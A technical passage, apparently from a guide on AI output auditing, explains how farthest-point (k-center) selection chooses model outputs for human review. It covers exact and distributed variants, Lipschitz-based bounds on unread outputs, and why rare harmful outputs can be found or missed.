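Finding the best selection for a particular pool may still be possible despite the hardness result. Sener and Savarese tried this for images. They first ran farthest-point selection to get a radius r. The optimal radius must be between r/2 and r, so their program picked a distance in the middle of that range and checked whether k new centres could bring every image within that distance of a centre. If they could, it searched the lower half of the range next. If not, it searched the upper half.

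Each test was an integer program, which is a set of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. Each image had a variable that was 1 if the image was a centre and 0 otherwise. Other variables recorded which centre covered which image, and the conditions required every image to have a close enough centre. A commercial solver, Gurobi, searched for values that met all the conditions.

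They timed this on 50,000 images, with 10,000 already labelled and 5,000 more to choose. Calculating all the pairwise distances took 104 seconds, and farthest-point selection then took 2. The integer programs took 244 seconds in total, at about 7.5 seconds each. The whole process took about six minutes and produced slightly more accurate classifiers than farthest-point selection alone.

Six minutes is short compared with the time people need to label 5,000 images, but larger pools could be much harder to solve, and there is no guarantee that the solver will finish in a reasonable time. The program also needs the distance between every pair of outputs, while farthest-point selection needs only the distances between outputs and centres. A full table for 100,000 outputs has ten billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A table for a million outputs would take up four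 terabytes.

Sener and Savarese also let the program leave up to one in 10,000 of the unlabelled images uncovered. An audit team that wants the radius to apply to every output should set this allowance to zero.

An exact search also loses the fixed order of picks. In the seven-output example, the best two centres are 30 and either 2 or 10, but the best three are 1, 11 and 30. A team that had read the best two and had time for one more could not reach the best three. Exact search is therefore most useful when the budget is certain and the team has a reason to want a smaller radius. It can at most halve the radius, so the team can decide in advance whether that gain would matter.

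### Pools too large for one run

Splitting agents' transcripts into steps can produce a pool of ten million outputs. At 1,000 four-byte numbers each, their embeddings take up 40 gigabytes. The program has to go through all of them again for every new centre. Several machines can share the work of finding one centre, but they have to find it before they can start looking for the next.

The main shortcuts run the method on part of the pool. They work because of what Wilson calls the subset lemma. If the program chooses k centres from any part of the pool, every output in that part is within 2R of one of them, where R is now the smallest possible radius for the whole pool. The earlier proof still applies because the k + 1 far-apart outputs also belong to the whole pool, so the best k centres for the whole pool must cover them too.

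#### Splitting the pool

McClintock and Wirth divide the pool among several machines. For example, a team could split ten million outputs into 50 parts of 200,000. Each machine picks 500 outputs from its own part, and one machine then runs the method again on the resulting 25,000 to choose the final 500. Every output is within 2R of a pick from its own part, and each of those picks is within 2R of a final centre, so by the triangle inequality every output is within 4R of a final centre. If the combined picks are still too many for one machine, the team can add another round, which increases the bound by another 2R.

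In their experiments, this was often about 100 times faster than running the method on the whole pool, and the radius was barely worse. The guarantee is twice as weak, but the results were much better than it requires.

Ceccarello and colleagues bring the guarantee back close to 2R by taking more picks from each part. Each machine makes k picks and records the radius for its part, which is at most 2R. It then keeps picking until the radius is at most ε/2 times that value. Every output is then within εR of a pick, so the final centres cover the pool within (2 + ε)R. For a guarantee of 2.5R, ε is 0.5, so each machine keeps picking until its radius is at most a quarter of the recorded value.

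The number of extra picks needed depends on how many directions the data vary in. The paper measures this with the doubling dimension D, the smallest number for which 2<sup>D</sup> balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Each machine needs at most k(4/ε)<sup>D</sup> picks. With k = 500 and ε = 0.5, this is 32,000 if D is 2, but more than 500 billion if D is 10. The formula may therefore give no useful limit for text embeddings. But in the paper's experiments, a modest number of extra picks noticeably reduced the radius.

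#### Running the method on a cover

Wilson reduces the pool to a δ-cover, a subset where every output in the pool is within distance δ of a member, and then runs farthest-point selection on the cover alone. By the subset lemma, every output in the cover is within 2R of a centre. Every other output is within δ of an output in the cover, so the radius for the whole pool is at most 2R + δ. If a team has removed near-duplicates and kept an output within 0.2 of each one removed, the remaining outputs are already a δ-cover with δ = 0.2.

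Wilson tested this on SUSY, a dataset of five million points with 18 numbers each, and on a million points with 100 numbers each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The covers contained about 2% of the points.

| Dataset | δ | Points in cover | Centres | Radius from whole pool | Radius from cover | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSY | 2.0 | 94,035 | 1,000 | 5.77 | 5.92 | 2.7% |
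| SUSY | 2.0 | 94,035 | 5,000 | 4.05 | 4.34 | 7.1% |
| MNIST | 1,500 | 19,496 | 1,000 | 2,039 | 2,142 | 5.1% |
| MNIST | 1,500 | 19,496 | 5,000 | 1,759 | 1,948 | 10.7% |

On these two datasets, choosing the centres was 50 to 57 times faster on the covers, and the radius increased by much less than δ. The increase is not always that small. Wilson gives an example with five points in which leaving out one point, 1 away from another, raises the radius from 2.24 to 3.61, an increase of more than δ. In another example, using a cover halves the radius because it stops the method from picking a badly placed point.

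The reported speeds also leave out the time to build the cover. Wilson's program goes through the points in order and keeps each one that is more than δ from every point already kept. For SUSY this could take up to 5 million × 94,035 distance calculations, or about 470 billion, while choosing 1,000 centres from the whole pool takes about 5 billion. Unless the team has a faster way to build the cover, the shortcut could take far longer than the run it replaces. It makes more sense when the team needs the cover anyway to remove near-duplicates, or can reuse it for many runs.

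#### Sampling and approximate search

A simple random sample is a poor substitute for a cover. A random 10% of the pool has a 90% chance of missing any particular output, including one far from everything else, so the covering radius for the whole pool could be very large. Random samples are better suited to the version of the problem that leaves some outliers uncovered. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2023) study that version in *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers*.

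*Fast Clustering using MapReduce* (2011) describes a safer way to use sampling, which is to sample repeatedly until most outputs are close to the sample and then add all those that are still far away. Running farthest-point selection on the resulting set gives a radius of at most 10R with high probability. McClintock and Wirth found their splitting method about 100 times faster, and it has a better guarantee, so splitting seems the better default.

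The program can also save time by accepting an output that is almost the farthest. *Fully Dynamic k-Center in Low Dimensions via Approximate Furthest Neighbors* (2023) proves that a small enough search error weakens the factor only from 2 to 2 + ε. Its method is for data with few dimensions, so a team with ordinary text embeddings would need a different search method.

Other methods read each output once as it arrives and keep only a small number in memory. Ceccarello and colleagues cite one that also achieves a factor of 2 + ε. Such a method could suit a company that doesn't want to store every conversation, although the program must keep the text of its current centres so that people can read them.

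#### Checking the final radius

After any of these shortcuts, the team can measure the true covering radius by comparing every output in the pool with the final centres. This takes n × k distance calculations, as many as a full run, but the program reads the pool only once and any number of machines can share the work.

The measured radius also limits how far the selection can be from optimal. If the final run had a radius of 0.60 on the subset and the radius for the whole pool is 0.63, the subset lemma implies that no selection of the same size can have a radius below 0.30. The measured radius is therefore at most 2.1 times the optimal one. If the check instead finds an output 1.1 from its nearest centre, the team can add that output to the audit and update the distances.

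## What the covering radius says about unread outputs

If people have read 500 centres with a covering radius of 0.6 and found all of them harmless, they still can't conclude anything about the other 99,500 outputs, because the factor-of-two guarantee concerns only distances. A dangerous output could be 0.6 from a harmless centre, or 0.01. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using loss, a measure of how badly a model does on an item. One item, picked at random, has a loss of 1 and every other item has a loss of 0. No method that looks at only a tiny share of the items can reliably estimate the total loss. If the one item is a harmful output in a pool of 100,000, then 500 audits have a 0.5% chance of including it, and reading the other outputs would not reveal that it exists.

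To conclude anything about unread outputs, overseers need an assumption that links labels to distances.

### If severity changes gradually

The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. Suppose reviewers score severity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). Severity is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two outputs x and y, the scores s(x) and s(y) differ by at most L per unit of distance:

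$$|s(x) - s(y)| \le L \cdot d(x, y)$$

Every unread output is within r of a centre, so its severity score differs from that centre's by at most L × r. With L = 0.5 and r = 0.6, an unread output scores at most 0.3 if its centre scored 0, and could score anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if its centre scored 0.5.

Most unread outputs are closer than r to a centre, so their own distances limit their severity more tightly than r does. A farther centre can give a tighter limit than the nearest one if it scored lower. For example, if an output is 0.5 from a centre that scored 0.4 and 0.6 from a centre that scored 0, the first centre limits its severity to 0.65 and the second to 0.3. Both limits hold, so the team can use the lower one.

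All of this depends on L, which nobody knows in advance. Audits can prove that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, two outputs 0.8 apart with scores of 0 and 0.6 show that L is at least 0.75. Farthest-point picks are a poor test because they are all at least r apart. With r = 0.6 and scores between 0 and 1, no two picks can show that L is above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If a harmless centre with a score of 0 had a dangerous near-copy 0.05 away with a score of 1, L would be at least 20, but the method would leave the near-copy unread. A team relying on a value of L should therefore also read pairs of outputs that are close together, such as some centres and their nearest neighbours.

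### Sener and Savarese's theorem

The theorem that Sener and Savarese used to justify farthest-point selection limits the average loss of a classifier trained on the labelled points. With probability at least 1 − γ:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in S}\ell(x_j,y_j)\right| \;\le\; r\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta B C)+\sqrt{\frac{B^2\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the gap between the classifier's average loss on all n outputs in the pool and its average loss on the set S of k labelled outputs, where ℓ(x, y) is the classifier's loss on output x with label y. Because the theorem assumes zero loss on the labelled outputs, the gap equals the average loss over the pool.

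On the right, r is the covering radius. λ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the most the loss can change per unit of distance while the label stays the same. λ<sub>η</sub> is the corresponding limit for the class probabilities, the chances that an output at a given point receives each label. B is the largest possible loss (the paper calls it L), and C is the number of possible labels. The last term accounts for randomness in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

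Suppose there are two labels, the loss is between 0 and 1, and λ<sub>ℓ</sub> and λ<sub>η</sub> are both 0.5. With r = 0.6, the first term is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2) = 0.9. For 100,000 outputs and γ = 0.05, the last term is 0.004. The average loss is therefore at most about 0.9, which is hardly informative because the loss cannot exceed 1. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1, the team would need a radius of about 0.064.

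The proof compares each unread output with a labelled one within distance r. Giving the unread output its neighbour's class probabilities changes its expected loss by at most r × λ<sub>η</sub>BC, because each of the C probabilities changes by at most r × λ<sub>η</sub> and multiplies a loss of at most B. Replacing its losses with the neighbour's changes the result by at most another r × λ<sub>ℓ</sub>. This leaves the neighbour's own loss, which is assumed to be zero. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value.

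The number of labels, k, appears only on the left side, so more labels improve the bound only if they reduce the radius. A random audit with the same radius as a farthest-point selection would get the same bound. Equilbey (2026) points out in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* that the proof never uses the optimality of the selection or even the triangle inequality.

The theorem makes five assumptions, and audits can break most of them:

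- **The loss is Lipschitz.** Sener and Savarese prove this for convolutional networks, but the constant can be enormous. It is √(C − 1)/C × α<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of layers with weights and α limits the sum of the absolute weights going into any neuron. With ten classes, 16 layers and α = 2, it is about 19,700. They note that α can be made arbitrarily small without changing any predicted label, but smaller weights also make the network less confident, which conflicts with the assumption of zero loss.
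- **The class probabilities are Lipschitz.** For harm labels, this is the most doubtful assumption.
- **The loss is bounded.** This holds for some losses, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It fails for cross-entropy, the loss that Sener and Savarese used in their experiments.
- **The outputs and their labels are independent draws from one distribution.** Steps from the same transcript are not independent, and neither are 300 replies to one persistent user. Farthest-point selection itself causes no problem here, because it doesn't look at the labels of unread outputs.
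- **The classifier has zero loss on every labelled output.** Sener and Savarese concede that this is not entirely realistic.

Equilbey shows that the proof needs more than zero training loss. Suppose every output's label is a coin flip and the classifier must give the same answer for every output. After training on one labelled output, it repeats that output's label and has zero training loss. The label probabilities and the classifier's answer are the same for every output, so both Lipschitz constants are 0 and the bound is close to 0 for a large pool. But the classifier is wrong about half the time. The proof needs zero loss for every label that a labelled output could have received, not just the one it received. With common losses, this requires each labelled output to have only one possible label, so the assumption fails when reviewers disagree about a borderline answer.

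### Average loss and the worst output

Theorem 1 limits the average loss, which can be low even when a classifier fails badly. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a classifier that calls every output harmless has an error rate of only 0.1%, but it misses all 100 harmful outputs.

Before averaging, the proof limits the expected loss of each unread output, but not the worst actual loss. An expected loss of 0.01 can mean a 1% chance of being completely wrong, which would come to about 995 errors across 99,500 unread outputs.

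The average distance to the nearest centre can limit an average more tightly than the covering radius does. Equilbey shows that if the labels of the audited outputs are certain, this distance can replace the radius, and the factor C disappears. In the numerical example, an average distance of 0.3 would reduce the first term from 0.9 to 0.3. But on 2,000 MNIST images, Equilbey found that farthest-point selection gave a larger average distance than random selection, because it labelled isolated images and left most of the pool farther from a labelled one. This may partly explain the method's mixed results in training experiments.

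The radius is more useful for limiting the largest error. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, prove such a limit for models that predict a number, such as a severity score. If the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true score, their result is:

$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{error at } x] \;\le\; r\,(\lambda_m + \lambda_s) + \varepsilon + \varepsilon_S$$

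Here λ<sub>m</sub> and λ<sub>s</sub> are the Lipschitz constants of the model's predictions and of the expected score. ε bounds how far scores for the same output typically differ from their average, and ε<sub>S</sub> is the model's largest expected error on the labelled outputs. Unlike Theorem 1, this result allows for noisy labels and an imperfect fit. If both constants are 0.5, r is 0.6, ε is 0.1 and ε<sub>S</sub> is 0.05, the expected error on any unread output is at most 0.75.

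In experiments on predicting molecular properties, farthest-point selection reduced the largest error much more than random selection did, but its average error was not significantly lower. This fits the theory, but harm may change much less smoothly between similar texts than energy does between similar molecules.

### Labels that flip

A small edit can change an output from harmless to harmful. For example, changing one argument from True to False can make a Python script download and run an update without checking the server's certificate. If reviewers label the original script harmless (0) and the edited one harmful (1), and their embeddings are 0.02 apart, L must be at least 1/0.02 = 50. With r = 0.6, the limit on how much worse an unread output can be is then at least 50 × 0.6 = 30, which is useless because scores only range from 0 to 1. A graded severity score helps with borderline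 cases, but not with this one if skipping the check really does make the script much more dangerous.

More generally, let D be the smallest distance between two outputs with different labels. L is then at least 1/D, so L × r is less than 1 only if r is less than D. In that case, every unread output must have the same label as its nearest centre, since any output with a different label is at least D away. The assumption is therefore useful for yes/no labels only when the audits already determine every label in the pool. Equilbey shows that Theorem 1 is even stricter, because its constant requires r to be less than D/C.

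Equilbey measured how many labels this would take for two pools of handwritten digits, one of 1,297 images and one of 2,000 MNIST images. The table shows some of the results.

| Pool and distance | D | Share labelled before farthest-point selection reached r < D | Minimum share for any selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 1.22 | 53.9% | at least 3.3% |
| MNIST, pixels | 3.78 | 89.5% | at least 18.7% |
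| MNIST, pixels scaled to length 1 | 0.46 | 88.8% | at least 8.6% |
| MNIST, features learned from 20,000 labels | 4.04 | 88.0% | at least 30.1% |

Any method would have had to label the whole pool to reach D/C. A harm audit may have two labels instead of ten, which makes D/C easier to reach. But its pool is usually much larger, and adding outputs can't increase D. Nearly identical text outputs can also have opposite labels, so there is little reason to expect better results in a harm audit.

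*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) gives a bound that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. Suppose each output receives the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. For any distance δ, the share of wrong labels is at most:

$$(1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

Coverage is the share of outputs within δ of a labelled one. Purity is the share of outputs that have the same label as every output within δ of them. A larger δ increases coverage but reduces purity. If coverage is 100% and purity is 70% at δ = 0.6, at most 30% of the labels are wrong. If coverage is 80% and purity is 95% at δ = 0.3, the limit falls to 25%.

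This describes yes/no labels better, because it allows some close pairs to disagree. But a team can't calculate purity without labels, and the bound is again on an average, which 100 harmful outputs in a pool of 100,000 would change only slightly.

### A weaker assumption

Axiotis and colleagues call Sener and Savarese's bounds "quite weak" and object that they rest on strong assumptions about how labels arise and on zero training loss. They also consider the loss of the current model instead of one retrained on the selection. Their own method first groups the items with k-means. It then assumes that the loss of an item e differs from the loss at the centre c<sub>i</sub> of its cluster by at most:

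$$|\ell(e)-\ell(c_i)| \le \Lambda_i\, d(e,c_i)^z$$

This is a form of Hölder continuity. With z = 1 and the same constant Λ<sub>i</sub> for every cluster, it is a Lipschitz condition that applies only between items and their cluster centres. Separate constants help in an audit because a cluster of computer code can have a large one without weakening the conclusions about a cluster of cooking advice. Flipped labels are still a problem, because a flip at distance 0.02 from the centre requires a constant of 50 if z is 1 and 2,500 if z is 2.

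The method measures the loss at each centre, then draws a random sample that favours items far from their centres or in clusters with high losses. With about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> sampled items, the error in the estimated total loss is at most ε times the sum of the total loss and twice the clustering cost. The clustering cost is the sum of the items' distances to their centres, each raised to the power z and multiplied by Λ<sub>i</sub>, so one remote item affects this cost less than it affects the covering radius.

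The result concerns a total, and the method can tolerate a small share of items that break the assumption. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but those items may be the rare harms an auditor is looking for.

The evidence for the assumption is also mostly about typical items. On MNIST with z = 2, 80% of images needed a constant of at most 0.014. Axiotis and colleagues give 0.059 as the maximum in the published paper but as the 99th percentile in the preprint. If the preprint is right, the worst 1% is unreported. For text, they found that a translation model's losses on two random examples differed by 242.86 on average, while its losses on an example and its cluster centre differed by 175.20, or 28% less. Distance was therefore somewhat informative about loss, but many nearby examples must still have had very different losses.

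*AMPO* also makes a Lipschitz assumption about language-model responses. Under this assumption, if training reduces the probability of one response to zero, the probability of another can't remain above a constant times the distance between them. This describes how training changes a model's behaviour, so even if it were exactly true, two responses that become less likely together could still differ in harmfulness.

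### What a smaller radius costs

Where severity does change gradually, a team can tighten its conclusions by reducing the radius. The number of extra centres this takes depends on how many directions the outputs vary in. Covering a line with intervals half as long takes twice as many intervals, covering a square with squares half as wide takes four times as many squares, and covering a cube with cubes half as wide takes eight times as many cubes. In d dimensions, halving the radius takes about 2<sup>d</sup> times as many centres. With d = 10, a budget of 100 becomes about 102,400, which is more than the whole pool of 100,000.

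| Effective dimensions | Centres needed to halve the radius achieved by 100 | Radius after doubling the budget, starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.56 |
| 20 | about 105 million | 0.58 |
| 30 | about 107 billion | 0.59 |

The relevant d is the data's intrinsic dimension, which is usually much smaller than the number of values in an embedding. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines intrinsic dimension, or effective dimension, as the smallest number of variables that capture the essential structure of the data. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it.

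TwoNN, a common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. Its median is 2 for points scattered uniformly at random along a line, but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of embeddings of 10,000 English Wikipedia texts. The estimates ranged from 11 to 81, depending on the embedding model and the instruction given to it, although some of the embeddings had 4,096 numbers. Outputs on a single topic may vary in fewer directions. For variations of medical texts written by language models, *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports estimates from 10 to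 21 for Mistral-7B and from 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B as the temperature, which controls how random a model's writing is, varied between 0.6 and 1.4. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that such estimates are sensitive to the choice of embedding model.

These values suggest that halving the radius will often take more labels than the budget allows, but they aren't exact predictions for a particular pool. The 2<sup>d</sup> rule assumes that outputs are spread fairly evenly. If they form a few tight clusters, the radius falls sharply once each cluster has a centre. TwoNN also estimates dimension only from distances between nearest neighbours. The covering radius with 500 centres is much larger than those distances, and the effective dimension may be different at that scale.

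A team can measure the cost for its own pool by continuing the selection beyond its budget without reading the extra picks. If k<sub>1</sub> centres give radius r<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> centres give r<sub>2</sub>, the effective dimension over that range is:

$$d = \frac{\ln(k_2/k_1)}{\ln(r_1/r_2)}$$

In Wilson's runs on whole pools, increasing the number of centres from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the radius by 30% on SUSY but only 14% on MNIST. By this formula, the effective dimension was about 4.5 for SUSY and 11 for MNIST. At those rates, halving the radius would take about 23 times as many centres on SUSY and about 1,900 times as many on MNIST.

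In high dimensions, a slightly better selection can reduce the radius as much as many additional audits would. With d = 10, reducing the radius by 10% takes about 2.9 times as many centres. If an exact search can achieve the same reduction with the original budget, it may be well worth the computing time.

Changing the embedding can also reduce the effective dimension. For one model, SFR-2, Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated 16 dimensions when the instruction was to group texts and 81 when it was to represent search queries. Covering the outputs would take far fewer labels in the first case, but the embeddings may leave out details that separate a harmful answer from a harmless one. Radii from different embeddings also aren't comparable. Dividing every distance by ten makes r ten times smaller and L ten times larger, so the limit on an unread output's severity doesn't change.

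## Which rare dangerous outputs are found and which are missed

Bounding the severity of every unread output requires strong assumptions about how severity changes with distance, but finding one example of a harm requires much weaker ones. If at least one harmful output is farther than r from every harmless output, people are certain to read a harmful output, even if almost identical outputs elsewhere in the pool have different labels.

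### When people cannot miss a harm

Let x be the remote harmful output. By the definition of the covering radius, at least one centre, possibly x itself, is within r of x. No harmless output is within r of x, so this centre is harmful, and someone has read it.

The same reasoning applies to any group of outputs. If at least one member is more than r from every output outside the group, the group must contain a centre, because otherwise that member would be more than r from every centre. The other members can be right next to outputs outside the group.

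The method's main advantage over random audits is that a group's size does not affect whether it gets an audit. A group of one output is as certain to get an audit as a group of 1,000, whereas 500 random audits of 100,000 outputs have only a 0.5% chance of including any particular output.

The argument holds for any selection with covering radius r, because it doesn't use the triangle inequality or the order of the picks. A team could pick outputs at random, measure the radius and make the same claim. But the radius would usually be larger, since a small random selection misses most isolated outputs.

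The covering radius is also the right quantity to minimise for this purpose. Suppose a selection's radius is larger than some distance g, so that an output x is farther than g from every centre. If the harmful outputs are x and everything within g of it, then x is farther than g from every harmless output, but nobody reads a harmful one. A selection can therefore rule out such misses only if its radius is at most g. If 500 farthest-point picks have a radius of 0.6, no selection of 500 outputs can rule out these misses for any g below 0.3. Sener and Savarese justified a small radius by its effect on a classifier's error, and avoiding these misses is a separate reason to want one.

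If r is 0.6 and the team finds that all 500 centres are harmless, any harmful output in the pool is within 0.6 of a harmless one. The team still can't rule out a harmful chemistry answer that is 0.1 from a harmless one.

A team can also choose the distance first and add centres until the radius falls below it. If the distance is 0.5, people will read an example of any kind of harm that includes an output at least 0.5 from every harmless output.

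A tight group may get only one audit, however many outputs it contains. The centres are all at least r apart, so a group whose members are all less than r from one another can contain at most one centre. If the person who reads that output labels it wrongly, no other output from the group will be labelled, and the mistake may go unnoticed. It may be worth asking a second person to check centres that are labelled harmless and represent many outputs.

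### Three cases with seven outputs

For example, with a budget of three and a start at 0, farthest-point selection picks 0, 30 and 12 from the seven outputs at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30. Every output is then within 2 of a pick, so r is 2.

Suppose the output at 30 is harmful. Its nearest neighbour is 18 away, so the radius would be at least 18 if it weren't picked. The radius after three picks is 2 whichever of the seven outputs is picked first, so the output at 30 is always among the three that people read.

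Now suppose that only the output at 11 is harmful. People miss it because it is 1 away from the output at 12, which they read and found harmless. A slightly larger budget doesn't help, because the fourth and fifth picks are the outputs at 2 and 10. The output at 11 comes sixth or seventh, when people have read almost the whole pool. A run that happened to start at 11 would find it.

Finally, suppose the outputs at 10, 11 and 12 are all harmful. The nearest harmless output, at 2, is 8 away from this cluster. Since 8 is more than r, the cluster must get at least one audit, and it gets one at 12. With a budget of two, the centres would be 0 and 30, the radius would be 12, and nobody would read any of the three harmful outputs.

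The program picks the same outputs in all three cases because it doesn't look at labels. In the last two, someone reads the output at 12, which reveals the harm if the whole cluster is harmful but not if only the neighbouring output at 11 is harmful.

Many rare harms may be like the one at 11. *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, by He and Carbonell, distinguishes rare categories from outliers. Outliers are typically scattered, while members of a rare category are often similar to one another and may form compact clusters. In real applications, these clusters often overlap with the majority. For example, fraudulent transactions might share a pattern and still lie among thousands of legitimate ones.

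He and Carbonell's method looks for places where the outputs suddenly become denser, and it needs an estimate of how many members the rare category has, say 50. The program finds the smallest distance within which at least one output has 50 neighbours, then counts how many outputs lie within that distance of each one. An output scores highly if its count is much larger than a nearby output's. Someone labels the highest-scoring output, and if it isn't from the rare category, the program compares counts over a wider area and tries again.

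In a test with 1,000 ordinary points and a tight group of 10, the method needed 3 labels to find a member of the group, while random sampling needed 101. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, it found all 20 categories after 125 labels, compared with 483 for random sampling.

Farthest-point selection could miss such a group entirely, so the two methods complement each other. But a team looking for an unknown harm can't easily estimate how many examples of it exist. He and Carbonell found that errors of up to 20% in the estimate had little effect on the results, whereas an audit team could be wrong by a factor of ten. Neither method is likely to find a single harmful output surrounded by harmless ones, like the one at 11, because it doesn't make its surroundings noticeably denser.

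### When harmless oddities use up the budget

An output far from the others may be harmless, such as garbled text, an answer in a rare language, or a table where every other response is a paragraph. Pelleg and Moore describe the same problem in astronomy in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*. In their example, existing theories explain 99.9% of the objects in a sky survey. Of the remaining anomalies, 99% are boring, such as satellite trails and optical artefacts, and only 1% deserve further research.

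With those proportions, a pool of 100,000 outputs would contain 100 anomalies, one of them important. A budget of 500 audits could cover all 100. A pool of ten million steps from agents' transcripts would contain 10,000 anomalies, 100 of them important. If all 500 audits went to anomalies, and the important ones were no more or less remote than the others, people would find about five of the important ones.

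Finding a harmful output is much harder when the harmless oddities are more remote than it is. Suppose 800 harmless oddities each lie at least 10 from everything else, including one another. One harmful output lies 5 from an output that people have already read, and 500 audits are left. Every unread oddity has a stored distance of at least 10, while the harmful output's is at most 5, so all 500 audits go to outputs with a stored distance of at least 10. When the budget runs out, at least 300 oddities are still unread and so is the harmful output. Reaching it would have needed a remaining budget of at least 801 audits.

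The guarantee still holds in this example. The final radius is at least 10, and the harmful output is within 5 of a harmless one. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so distances of 1.0 and 0.5, which are more typical for embeddings of length 1, would give the same result.

How much of the budget odd outputs use depends on how many distinct kinds there are, not on how many outputs there are. Suppose the 800 odd outputs come in eight kinds, such as eight rare languages, with members of the same kind within 3 of one another. After eight audits, one of each kind, every odd output would be within 3 of an audited one, and the harmful output, still 5 from its nearest centre, could be audited next. But if one of the languages contained a harmful answer within 3 of the harmless one that people read, they could miss it in the same way as the output at 11.

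Farthest-point selection also picks unusual examples first in experiments with images. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), its first picks included airplanes against unusual backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars and birds partly hidden behind bushes. When the pool included corrupted images, it picked noisy, blurry and distorted ones. It picked representative images only after it had covered much of the space. *Learning to Detect Interesting Anomalies* (2022) notes that very noisy but uninteresting examples are common in real systems.

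A team can gauge how serious the problem is by running the selection past its budget and checking the stored distances. If the distances stay near 10 for 800 picks and then drop to 5, there are hundreds of isolated outputs. If a small sample of these is mostly garbled, a simple filter could move garbled text to a separate pool. The guarantee would no longer cover that pool, so the team should read some of it too.

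Another option is to learn from the labels which anomalies are interesting. *Learning to Detect Interesting Anomalies* describes a system that changes its features in response to a user's labels. In one demonstration, the interesting anomalies had formed a large cluster by round 15 and were completely separate from the other points by round 30. Because such a system needs labelled examples of the kind of anomaly it should find, it would help most in an audit after people have found a first example of a harm.

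Pelleg and Moore instead fit a statistical model that divides the data into groups and, from each group, choose the points that fit it worst. In a survey of 1.4 million objects, a person would have had to label only 250 before seeing a member of the smallest class, which had 24 objects. They also tested choosing the points that fit the whole model worst, which they compare to choosing the points farthest from any labelled one. In an illustration with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 in a small circle, this method would reach the circle only after someone had labelled all the points at the extremes of the X. On space shuttle data, however, it was the second-best method, finding every class in 11 rounds of labelling, while choosing from each group took five.

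Farthest-point selection can be run separately on different parts of the pool. Suppose a harmful output is 0.3 from everything else in a dense region of cooking advice. A run on the whole pool with a radius of 0.6 may skip it. A separate run on the cooking advice that uses 100 audits and reaches a radius of 0.25 will select it for people to read, because no other output in that region is within 0.25 of it. The rest of the pool then has 100 fewer audits, so its radius will be larger.

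### Leaving some outputs uncovered

Robust k-center deals with outliers by letting the program ignore some of them. Besides the k centres, it chooses up to z outputs to leave uncovered and minimises the largest distance for the rest:

$$\min_{\substack{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = k\\ Z \subseteq X,\ |Z| \le z}}\ \ \max_{x \in X \setminus Z}\ \ \min_{s \in S}\ d(x, s)$$

Z is the set of uncovered outputs, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the ordinary problem. For a given set of centres, leaving out the z outputs farthest from their nearest centres gives the smallest radius. The robust radius is therefore the (z + 1)th largest distance from an output to its nearest centre.

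With two centres, the smallest radius that covers all seven example outputs is 10, which requires one centre at 30 and the other at 2 or 10. Leaving the output at 30 uncovered cuts the radius to 1, with centres at 1 and 11. Leaving out any other single output reduces it to 9 at best.

This is a clear improvement for grouping data, but in a search for rare harm it means that nobody reads the output at 30, which the ordinary guarantee protects best. The robust version guarantees that a harm will get an audit only when at least z + 1 harmful outputs are each farther than the robust radius from every harmless output. At most z of them can be left uncovered, so at least one has a centre within the robust radius, and that centre must be harmful.

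Sener and Savarese regard k-center's sensitivity to outliers as a weakness, so their exact search may leave one in 10,000 outputs uncovered, or ten in a pool of 100,000. Ten missing images hardly matter when training a classifier on thousands of others, but ten unread outputs could include every dangerous one in the pool.

A team can avoid this loss by also reading the uncovered outputs. In the seven-output example, that means reading 1, 11 and 30, which is the best ordinary selection of three. Adding the z uncovered outputs as centres gives an ordinary selection of k + z outputs with the same radius, so the robust version needs z fewer audits because it leaves the z most remote outputs unread. With a budget of 500 and z = 10, the team could choose 490 centres and read the other 10 too. With 800 oddities, reading them all would exceed the budget.

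#### Why a simple fix fails

Removing the farthest outputs after an ordinary farthest-point run can still leave a large radius, because the run may already have picked an outlier as a centre. With a budget of two and a start at 0, for example, the run picks 0 and the outlier at 30. If the program then ignores the output farthest from these centres, the one at 12, the radius is still 11, compared with the best possible 1. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) describes this risk for its own method, which may later discard outputs it has chosen as centres and therefore takes its centres from only part of the pool.

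Another simple change is to skip the z farthest outputs at every step and pick the next farthest. In the example, this picks 0 and 12, leaves 30 uncovered and has a radius of 2. But it has no guarantee and can do badly on real data.

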